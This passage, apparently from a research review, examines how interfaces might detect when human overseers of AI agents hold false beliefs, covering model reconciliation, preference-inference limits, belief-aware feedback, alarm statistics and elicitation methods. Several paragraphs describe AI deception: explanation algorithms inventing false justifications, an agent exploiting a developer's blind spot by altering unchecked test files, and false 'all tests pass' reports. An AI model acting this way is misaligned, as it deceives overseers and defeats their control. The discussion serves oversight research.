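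The gains in efficiency were small. Sessions were no shorter, and teachers were no more confident about what the learner knew. The teachers' better choice of cards shows that the feedback helped, but the learner's estimates of their beliefs could still have been inaccurate, because the researchers had no direct measure of those beliefs to compare them with.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked teachers to state their intentions, so the researchers did not have to infer them. In an online study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a Sudoku-like puzzle with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. They showed it three tokens at a time. Participants had to work out for themselves that three blue tokens taught the robot the concept "blue" and three tokens of different shapes taught it "unique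 shapes".

Each time, the teacher wrote up to ten words about what they meant to teach, and a language model matched the words to a list of concepts. A mismatch score then compared this with what the robot had learned:

*S* = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

The score is 1, a complete mismatch, if a teacher means to show large tokens but places three small ones, or if the robot learns nothing. If a teacher means to show different shapes and colours but the tokens differ only in colour, the formula gives 0, a perfect match, because the one concept the robot learned was intended. Richter and colleagues give this case a score of 0.5, which is what they would get by dividing by the two intended concepts. An oversight interface would need the second calculation, because the first does not count any concept the person wrongly thinks the system has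 learned.

Richter and colleagues divided participants into three groups of 50. Those who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught the robot well enough to reach 80.9% of the maximum score on average, compared with 73.4% for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 68.3% for those who got no such feedback. The difference between the first two groups was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, and would not have been significant on the more usual two-sided test.

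People who received the mismatch feedback were also no more likely to say they understood the robot. When asked on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. People taught by Tian and colleagues' robot arm likewise improved without reporting better understanding.

### Finding the smallest useful correction

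Once an interface has an estimate of what a person believes about an agent, it needs a way to select which errors to correct, because listing all of them could obscure the ones that matter. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes looking for the smallest correction that makes the agent's plan make sense to the person, an approach called model reconciliation.

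Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, because otherwise it could fall over. To carry a block to another place, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem sees no reason for the tuck. Their model differs from the robot's in three ways, because they don't know that:

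- moving requires a tucked arm
- moving requires a lowered torso
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

A plan makes sense to someone if their model contains no cheaper way of reaching the goal. If *π* is the robot's plan, *E* is a set of corrections and *C* is the cost of a plan, the program looks for the smallest *E* that satisfies:

*C*(*π*, *f̃* + *E*) = min *C*(*π*′, *f̃* + *E*)

The minimum is over all possible plans *π*′, and *f̃* + *E* is the person's model after the corrections. If each action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4, but the person initially sees a plan that costs 3. The table shows what happens if they learn only one of the missing facts.

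| Fact the person learns | Best plan in the person's view | Does the robot's plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, because the robot doesn't appear to crouch |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | No, because the tuck still looks unnecessary |

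The first fact is enough by itself, so it is the smallest correction. But if the person later learned that moving requires a lowered torso, without learning that tucking lowers it, the robot's plan would look wrong again. Including the third fact in the original explanation would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about the remaining differences can't undo it.

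The method assumes that the program already knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work on finding explanations that suit several possible user models when the true one is unknown. There may also be more than one smallest correction, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some of these corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

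Model reconciliation deals with plans that surprise people, but an overseer's most dangerous mistake may be to find a bad plan reasonable. Suppose a coding agent plans to delete tables from a live database, but the developer thinks it is working on a test copy. The plan already makes sense to the developer, so model reconciliation would not correct the mistake. An oversight interface would also need to search for any fact that would lead the person approving a plan to reject it.

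*MindHelper* (2026), which describes a household robot that detects people's false beliefs, has a similar limitation. The robot mentions a false belief only if the belief prevents the person from finishing their task. That is sensible for a household helper, but an overseer's false belief can cause harm by letting the work continue.

### Testing explanations with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea in a mock search and rescue mission. In the first study, 22 people played a robot in a damaged building and explained their route to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest kind of explanation that would suffice, so people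 do sometimes explain plans the way the algorithm does.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside, who had the outdated map. For each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the player judged whether it was the best one or just one that worked. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly.

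This shows that people can understand and use such explanations, but not how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison group without them. The researchers had also supplied the outdated map, so the program did not have to infer what the player believed.

Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. An interface that treated every "why?" as a sign of a mistaken model would therefore raise many false alarms. Players also differed widely in how often they asked, so the same number of questions could mean different things for different people.

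A robot can also avoid explanations by choosing a route that fits the person's map. In this study, such routes had an average path cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes. They would also leave the person's outdated map uncorrected.

The wording of a question can reveal more about a person's beliefs than the fact that they asked it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, they presumably think it can see one. A language model compares the question with the robot's records to find out whether the robot recognises cups, sees this one, and can currently pick it up. This can locate the misunderstanding without a full model of the user's beliefs.

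In tests based on 40 recorded scenes, the system's explanations and suggestions were right between 78% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system improves users' understanding.

The user can also correct the robot, for example when it has recorded a closed drawer as open. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes starting this kind of conversation whenever a person's actions contradict the robot's expectations, since either could be wrong. For the same reason, an oversight interface should check an agent's account of itself against logs and permission files before using that account to correct an overseer.

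### Who should run the estimator

Model reconciliation also carries the danger, raised earlier, that an AI could exploit its overseer's false beliefs. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that the reconciliation algorithm offers only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. If a designer removes that rule, the algorithm may choose a false explanation because it is shorter than a true one.

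In one example, a rescuer takes a winding route because rubble blocks several passages. A truthful explanation has to mention all the blockages, but falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would justify the route by itself. A system can produce a lie like this without malice if its goal rewards brief explanations or efficient teamwork. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) likewise warns that model reconciliation could move a person towards a model that the AI's own model contradicts.

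Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about this and other ways of misleading a teammate for the good of a rescue mission. Opinion was divided, and most people were clearly for or against. They were more accepting when the misled teammate was a robot. The survey provides little evidence about oversight, where the person needs accurate information to decide whether to stop the system.

An agent could also exploit a false belief without lying. If it predicted that a developer never expects changes to the test files, it could make changes there that the developer would be unlikely to check. Researchers have already used second-order models to mislead people. Brooks and Szafir cite a 2014 system by Gray and Breazeal that planned its actions to fool a human competitor.

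*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for AI that builds a model of the user and helps the user build an accurate model of the AI. The card-sorting learner did something like this when it told teachers what it had not yet understood.

A program outside the agent can also estimate what the person believes. In Richter and colleagues' study, a separate program called the supervisor calculated the mismatch score, so that participants would not think the robot could read their stated intentions. Brooks and Szafir's method requires only the person's actions, the situation and a list of possible beliefs, so a separate program could run it too. An oversight interface could send corrections to the overseer without giving the agent the estimates.

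This would limit the hazard but not remove it. An agent that reads the overseer's instructions and sees which changes they reject could form its own estimate of what they believe. The estimates in the interface's records could also reach a later version of the agent if its developer used those records as training data.

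## Theory of telling a wrong belief from a different aim or from noise

Any program that interprets an overseer's clicks has to decide whether they reflect a wrong belief, a different aim or noise. The experiments so far mostly settled this in advance. Golub's monkeys plainly wanted to hit the target, and Brooks and Szafir had taught their players how each robot moved. Nobody has fixed a working developer's aims or beliefs in this way, and theorists have asked what we can infer from behaviour when both are unknown.

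### One approval, three explanations

The developer sees "all tests pass" and must decide whether to rerun the tests. Let *q* be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that the report is false. Let *H* be the harm they expect if they miss a false report, and *K* the cost of a rerun, both in minutes of work. A developer who wants to lose as little time as possible reruns the tests when:

*q* · *H* > *K*

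Suppose 30% of reports are false, a missed fault takes 50 minutes to repair, and a rerun takes 10. A developer who knows all this expects to lose 15 minutes by skipping the rerun, so they do it. Three other developers skip it:

| Developer | *q* | *H* | *K* | Expected loss from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the agent | 5% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Expects little harm | 30% | 20 | 10 | 6 |
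| In a hurry | 30% | 50 | 20 | 15 |

The hurried developer gives each minute of the rerun twice the weight, because a deadline is close and repairs can wait until afterward. Only the first developer has a mistaken model of the agent. The hurried one may be mistaken about the project, or may mind bugs less.

An interface could provide more information by recording which reruns each developer skips. The first developer would rerun tests that took less than 2.5 minutes, the second would accept up to 6 minutes, and the third up to 7.5. But the 2.5 minutes is *q* multiplied by *H*, and the two can't be determined separately from the clicks. A developer who expects 5% of reports to be false and each false report to cause 50 minutes of harm behaves the same as one who expects 25% and 10 minutes.

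People also make slips, which the softmax rule allows for. Random slips should cancel out over many decisions, but a false belief biases every decision in the same direction. If a developer repeatedly skips reruns because of a false belief, a program that treats all errors as random will therefore infer that they don't care about bugs.

### The argument that behaviour is never enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can solve this problem by itself. They start from the premise that behaviour depends on two things an observer can't see. One is a reward function *R*, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The other is a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases, forgetfulness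 and false beliefs. If *π* lists what the person does in every situation, then:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

In the earlier formula for an overseer's action, *R* corresponds to the costs *c*, and the planner includes the internal model *f̃* and the decision rule *D*.

The next premise is that the observer already knows *π* completely. The observer can therefore predict every action, and more data would add nothing. The observer only has to divide *π* into a planner and a reward function.

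Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because whatever the person wants, there is a possible planner that ignores those wants and always produces the behaviour *π*. For detecting false beliefs, it matters more that any planner capable of producing the behaviour will do so under some reward function. Whatever an interface assumes about the developer's beliefs, some set of priorities would therefore explain the clicks.

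Many of these explanations are absurd, so an obvious reply is to prefer the simplest one, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. For a developer who approves everything unchecked, they are:

| What the planner does | What the person wants | The developer on this account |
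|---|---|---|
| Ignores wants and repeats the observed behaviour | Nothing | Approves by reflex |
| Picks the most wanted action | Whatever they in fact do | Wants to approve unchecked, and succeeds |
| Picks the least wanted action | Anything except what they in fact do | Hates approving unchecked, and always does it |

The absurd explanations of a person's behaviour *π* are simple because each is a program that generates *π* plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, since every explanation must contain enough information to generate *π*. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any explanation also leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

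Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the final step but do not prove it. They expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. They also note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a sensible explanation contains information the behaviour does not. The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, so the theorem covers only languages that pass a test of reasonableness.

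They conclude that an observer must bring assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and can't get those assumptions from observation alone. People often reach similar judgments about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is close to the overseer's case. Alice holds a very strong hand that Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two explanations give her opposite aims and opposite beliefs, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could tell which is right by watching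 Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's hand. We would then know what she believes, so her choice would reveal her aim, provided we also assume that she acts sensibly on it.

The result matters less in practice because an interface doesn't need a complete account of the overseer's mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many similar beliefs may lead to identical predictions in the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system holds. Raising an alarm doesn't require telling such beliefs apart, although making a correction may. The same paper, which is about AI systems, describes attribution as even less certain when an observer knows neither the system's goals nor its beliefs. Overseers often know neither when they try to understand an agent.

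### Assumptions that restore an answer

The impossibility proof allows any planner and any reward function. Researchers who recover beliefs in practice rule out most of them, often by assuming that they know what the person is trying to do.

Professional tennis is a good case, because a server presumably wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, analysed whether players served to the receiver's left, right or body. They calculated each server's best strategy and found that it would significantly raise the chance of winning for most of the elite players. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as an example of recovering people's beliefs, here about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. Recovering these beliefs requires assuming that servers care only about winning the game and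 that their beliefs take a fairly simple form.

A simple form is necessary because behaviour gives us so few numbers. If a developer faces ten kinds of situation with two options in each, complete knowledge of their behaviour gives ten probabilities, one for each situation. By the survey's count, fully describing the developer's rewards, patience and beliefs about what follows each action takes 211 numbers.

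To infer what people want from their behaviour, economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption is useless for detecting a mistaken overseer because it rules out the mistake from the start. According to the survey, a model can also fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. For example, if an analyst defines each action's reward as the logarithm of how often the person chooses it, the fit is exact whatever the person wants.

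The impossibility result also holds when several tasks are observed, because *π* already covers every situation. Several tasks help when something else is fixed, as when Reddy and colleagues combined known goals, shared controls and a limited set of possible beliefs. An employer could similarly fix a developer's goals by ruling that a missed fault counts as 50 minutes of harm. The interface would then check approvals against the employer's standard. If a developer privately disagreed with that standard, the interface would report the developer as mistaken about the agent.

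Researchers can also limit which models of human reasoning they consider, based on known human biases or on data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested the use of data by training a program to imitate how a person plans. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learnable planner was only an approximation, and replacing an exact planner with it reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends combining data with known biases.

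Overseers who are still learning about an agent need a different restriction, because their behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of learner who start out choosing badly and improve. One does about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, and the other gradually settles into the softmax rule. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what such a learner wants and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

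Whichever restriction a program uses, accurate predictions are weak evidence that it has identified the person's beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicted the destinations of simulated agents from their movements among 24 places, some of which the agents believed were closed. The full program represented both the agents' desires and their beliefs, but a version without the belief component predicted destinations about as well, and at some points slightly better. The agents believed at most five places were closed at a time, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. Similarly, if most of a developer's work didn't involve databases, their belief about database code would hardly affect predictions, even if it mattered a great deal on the day they edited a live database.

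### Correcting feedback for what a person believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) aim to learn what a person values from feedback the person gives while mistaken about what the AI did.

The motivating case is an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it. Evaluators who were fooled gave positive feedback, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

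Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is grasped". Let *λ*ᵢ be how far the behaviour really has feature *i*, *ε*ᵢ how far the evaluator believes it does, and *r*ᵢ how much the evaluator values that feature. The true value *G* adds up the features the behaviour has, and the feedback *G*_O adds up the features the evaluator thinks it has:

*G* = Σ *λ*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ

*G*_O = Σ *ε*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ

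Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 and smooth movement at 2. The hand moves smoothly to a point in front of the ball and stops.

| Feature | Worth | Really present | Believed present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball grasped | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth movement | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The true value is 2, but the evaluator gives a score of 12. A system that treats this score as accurate learns that stopping in front of the ball is worth 12. If the system has a model of what the evaluator believed, it can instead credit the extra 10 to grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

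Even perfect knowledge of an evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer their aims. In another of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and never believes that any of them has a security vulnerability, although one does. The scores would therefore be the same whether the evaluator hated or loved vulnerabilities, and a system trained on this feedback could end up rewarding them.

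Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined about the true value. Suppose the worth of each feature changes by some amount *d*ᵢ. If Σ *ε*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ is zero for everything the evaluator has scored, the change is consistent with the feedback. The ambiguity is the set of effects, Σ *λ*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ, that all such changes have on the true value. In the code example, any change to the worth of a vulnerability is consistent with the feedback.

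A belief model is complete when it leaves no ambiguity, meaning that any change the feedback can't detect also makes no difference to the true value. This holds if the real features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums, with negative weights allowed, of features the evaluator believed were present in something they scored.

Completeness can hold even if the evaluator makes some mistakes. Suppose the evaluator gives the block with the missed vulnerability a 3, because they see only valid code. They then notice a vulnerability in another valid block and give it −7. The difference shows that they value a vulnerability at −10, so the system can correct the first score to −7, although the evaluator still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in that block.

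Nobody knows an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute model is good enough. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the evaluator's true values and their feedback, whatever those values are. A complete model that covers the evaluator's real one leads to the right answer even if it describes behaviour in different terms. However, a covering model may leave more ambiguity than the real one, and never leaves less.

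They propose using the internal activity of a capable AI model as the substitute's features. They suggest imitating the evaluator's beliefs by prompting that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

### Solving for beliefs instead of values

Lang and Forré infer values by treating beliefs as known. An interface that looks for mistaken overseers has to do the reverse, which is harder even though the formula for feedback is the same.

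Suppose an evaluator scores five behaviours, each with four features. If we know the evaluator's beliefs, the scores give five equations with four unknowns, because each feature has the same worth in every behaviour. If we know the evaluator's values instead, the five equations have twenty unknowns, because the evaluator can believe something different about each feature of each behaviour. In that case, every further score adds one equation and four unknowns.

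An analyst can resolve this ambiguity in two ways. One is to assume that the beliefs follow a pattern, for example that the developer gives every "all tests pass" report the same 95% chance of being right. This leaves only one number to estimate, but the analyst will miss any belief that the agent is worse at database code. The other is to have the evaluator score the same behaviour for several known purposes. If they score the video once for grasping alone and once for smoothness alone, the two scores show what they think happened. Approvals carry less information than scores, since clicking "approve" shows only that the total was high enough.

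### What five unchecked approvals show

A detector could consider only whether an overseer is mistaken or accurate, and update its answer with Bayes' rule. In an invented example, suppose 20% of developers wrongly believe that the agent's reports are right 95% of the time, and the rest know that the true figure is 70%. Mistaken developers approve 90% of reports without rerunning the tests, and accurate developers approve 60% without rerunning them.

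An unchecked approval is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely from a mistaken developer as from one who is not mistaken, so each one multiplies the odds that the developer is mistaken by 1.5. Those odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After five unchecked approvals in a row, they are 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9, a probability of about 65%.

This evidence disappears if developers with an accurate model of the AI are so busy that they also approve 90% of reports without checking them, because each approval then leaves the odds unchanged.

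| Unchecked approvals | Accurate developers skip 60% of checks | Accurate developers skip 90% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 46% | 20% |
| 5 | 65% | 20% |
| 10 | 94% | 20% |

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for systems that learn a person's preferences from records of the past. If two possible situations would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only those records, however long they are, will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The proof leaves three ways to avoid this limit: reliable statements from the person, interventions that change what happens, and justified assumptions that exclude one of the situations.

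In practice, only some accurate developers will be hurried. Say 20% of developers are mistaken, 20% are accurate but hurried, and 60% are accurate with time to check. After five unchecked approvals, a developer has about a 42% chance of being mistaken and the same chance of being accurate but hurried. More unchecked approvals would rule out the unhurried accurate developers, but the chance of a mistaken belief would never rise above 50%.

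The result also depends heavily on the assumed rates. If accurate developers skip 75% of checks, five unchecked approvals raise the probability to only 38%, instead of the 65% calculated earlier. To estimate these rates, someone would have to observe developers whose beliefs they already knew. The calculation also treats the five approvals as independent, but approvals made in one rushed afternoon share a cause, so they are weaker evidence.

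### Asking for a forecast

A direct question can separate developers whose clicks look the same. The interface could include the question "Of the next 100 reports that all tests pass, how many will be right?" A mistaken developer should answer about 95, and an accurate one about 70, whether or not they are in a hurry. The question is about *q* alone, so the answer shouldn't depend on how much the developer minds bugs or how long a rerun takes.

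Real answers would be less clear-cut, and experiments would have to show how well people answer such questions. Suppose 90% of mistaken developers give an answer closer to 95, but so do 10% of accurate ones. An answer near 95 then multiplies the odds of a mistaken belief by 9. In the case where haste made the approvals uninformative, one such answer raises the probability of a mistaken belief from 20% to 69%, and an answer near 70 lowers it to about 3%. For the mixed group, five unchecked approvals and an answer near 95 raise the probability to 87%.

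If a developer answers 70 and still approves everything unchecked, the remaining explanations include being in a hurry and expecting little harm from a missed fault. The interface could then ask how long a missed fault would take to repair. If the developer says 20 minutes and the usual figure is 50, that would suggest a mistake about the project. Correcting it takes different information from correcting a mistake about the agent.

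### How many alarms would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if few overseers are mistaken. Suppose 5% of developers have the false belief, and the detector identifies 80% of them but also raises an alarm for 10% of accurate developers. Among 1,000 developers, the results would be:

| | Mistaken | Accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
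| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. Catching every mistaken developer would raise that share only to 34%, because most alarms come from the much larger group of accurate developers. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 46%. At the original 10% rate, an accurate developer checked every week could expect about five false alarms a year.

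The share of correct alarms also depends on when the detector runs. If an update to the agent left 20% of developers with a false belief, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An interface that has a record of updates should therefore give more weight to an alarm raised just after one.

### Which errors cost more

An alarm that is right 30% of the time may still be worthwhile. Suppose each alarm takes five minutes of a developer's time. The 135 alarms take 675 minutes and correctly flag 40 mistaken developers, so they save time overall if each correct alarm saves more than about 17 minutes.

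More generally, an alarm is worth raising when *P* · *B* > *A*, where *P* is the probability that the overseer is mistaken, *B* is the loss that a correction would prevent, and *A* is the loss from raising the alarm. If the alarm takes five minutes, *P* must be above 50% to justify it for a mistake that would waste ten minutes on a prototype, but only above 0.8% for one that would waste ten hours on a live database. Since 5% of developers are mistaken to begin with, everyone working on the database should get the reminder, and no detector is needed.

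This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect developers' responses to later ones. Developers who have learned that most alarms are wrong may start to dismiss them as automatically as they approve reports. If they read every alarm but ignore half of the correct ones, each correct alarm they act on has to save 34 minutes to make up for the time the alarms take.

A quick first response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. When the detector flags a developer, the interface could first show the forecast question, and interrupt only if the answer is near 95. With the answer rates assumed earlier, 36 of the 40 mistaken developers would be interrupted, along with about 10 of the 95 accurate ones, so about 79% of interruptions would be right. If the question takes one minute and the interruption five, the total time falls from 675 minutes to about 360, though four more mistaken developers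 go uncorrected. These figures assume that the detector and the question make unrelated errors. Someone who always skips checks and also answers questions carelessly could be misclassified by both.

Mistaking one cause for another can lead to an unhelpful response. If the interface classifies haste as a false belief, it gives a busy developer more to read. When it classifies a false belief as haste, a manager may extend the deadline, but the developer won't use the extra time to rerun tests they consider unnecessary.

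The wording of the correction affects how much harm a false alarm does. A developer with an accurate view of the agent who is told that 70 of its last 100 reports were right loses only the time it takes to read the message. If told instead to trust the agent less, the same developer could lower a correct estimate of 70% to 50%, which is the kind of mistake the detector was meant to find.

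## Asking overseers what they expect the AI to do

An interface that asks developers for a forecast is informative only if their answers reflect what they expect. Researchers have questioned people about AI systems in many ways, which differ in what they reveal and in whether anyone can check the answers.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their field than on any theory of what a mental model is. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, adds that the methods rest on different assumptions about what counts as a mental model, so their results are hard to compare.

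The table shows how the developer who approves "all tests pass" reports might answer four kinds of question.

| Method | The developer's answer | What an interface could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or drawing | "It works like a careful colleague" | Nothing directly |
| Knowledge test | "It can't write to the live database" | The agent's permissions |
| Trust questionnaire | "I can trust the agent": 6 out of 7 | Nothing directly |
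| Prediction test | "95 of the next 100 reports will be right" | Independent reruns of the tests |

### Interviews and knowledge tests

Interviews are most useful early on, when nobody knows which beliefs matter. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who were developing tools in which several AI agents work together. The interviewees demonstrated their tools and explained how they understood them. They described the agents as teams with roles such as assistant or reviewer. They also described errors spreading between agents and agents getting stuck in unproductive loops.

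Calling an agent a "reviewer" could hide a person's mistaken belief that it provides an independent check. A human reviewer often notices what the author overlooked, but a reviewer agent built on the same language model as the coding agent may overlook the same things. The interview alone doesn't show whether a person holds this belief, but a follow-up question could, such as "If the coding agent misreads the instructions, how often will the reviewer agent notice?"

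A knowledge test checks whether an overseer knows a specific fact. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks a coding agent can't read files that a .gitignore file excludes from version control. If the agent can read them, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. A single question about whether the agent can read those files would expose the mistake.

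Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee good oversight, however. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, studied 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant that suggests sentences. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generates and filters its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

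People who had watched the longer video did better on three questions about the assistant's inner workings. But their letters contained about two-thirds of a standard deviation more errors per word, as measured by Grammarly. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The researchers' ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much, but the evidence for this is modest. In the better-informed group, 42% were native English speakers, compared with 67% in the other group, although the researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions. An earlier pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite.

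The knowledge test's seven questions also left out the fact that mattered most for oversight, which was how often a suggestion would contain a mistake. Someone could have answered them all correctly while expecting one faulty suggestion in fifty. By contrast, the correctly informed drivers in Beggiato's simulator study had read about the situations their cruise control might not handle.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

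Researchers who study trust in AI mostly use questionnaires. The most popular one has 12 statements, seven expressing trust in the system and five expressing distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general and treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The questionnaire reached acceptable quality only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate attitudes. A single attitude, with trust and distrust as opposite ends, explained the answers to the 12 statements poorly.

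The difference affects what a score means. Suppose one person answers 6 to all 12 statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and another answers 4 to all of them. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five distrustful statements, so that a 6 counts as a 2, then average all 12. The first person scores 4.3 and the second 4.0. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show that the first person is high in both, while the second has no strong feelings. An overseer might reasonably both trust and distrust an agent that writes good interface code and bad database code.

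### Scoring a forecast

In a prediction test, a person forecasts what an AI will do in a new case, or whether it will succeed. Kandul and colleagues (2023) define predictability as a person's ability to foresee an AI's output, and they consider it essential for human control. Predicting an AI's output doesn't require understanding how the AI works, because someone could predict its performance from its past accuracy alone.

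The Brier score is a common way to evaluate such forecasts. Let *p* be the forecast probability that a report is right, and let *y* be 1 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for each report is (*p* − *y*)², and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

The developer who always says 95% gets a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025 when a report is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is false. If 70% of reports are right, the average is:

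0.70 × 0.0025 + 0.30 × 0.9025 = 0.2725

Someone who always says 70% would score:

0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21

The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the developer's 25-point error. In general, if the true chance is *r*, the expected score is *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². The second term is zero when *p* equals *r*, so people who want a good score should state the probability they believe.

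People also get a better Brier score if they know which reports are likely to be false. Suppose 40 of every 100 reports are about database code, and all 30 false reports are among those 40. The table compares three developers.

| Forecast that a report is right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every report | 25 points | 0.2725 |
| 70% for every report | 0 | 0.21 |
| 25% for database code, 100% for the rest | 0 | 0.075 |

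An analyst finds the calibration error by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of reports in each group that were right. The last two developers score equally well, although only one of them knows which reports to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used a measure of this kind and found that people's confidence in language models' answers was less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people were mainly overconfident.

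A score based on only a few reports can mislead. If 70% of reports are right, there is about a 15% chance that at most one of the next ten will be false. In that case, a developer who says 95% will outscore one who says 70%. Over 50 reports, the chance that the overconfident developer scores higher falls to about 2%. An interface with a long record of the agent's performance could avoid this by comparing the developer's forecast directly with that record.

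### Expecting an AI to behave like a person

Prediction tests show that people often expect an AI to resemble a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve school maths problems. Participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, but its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

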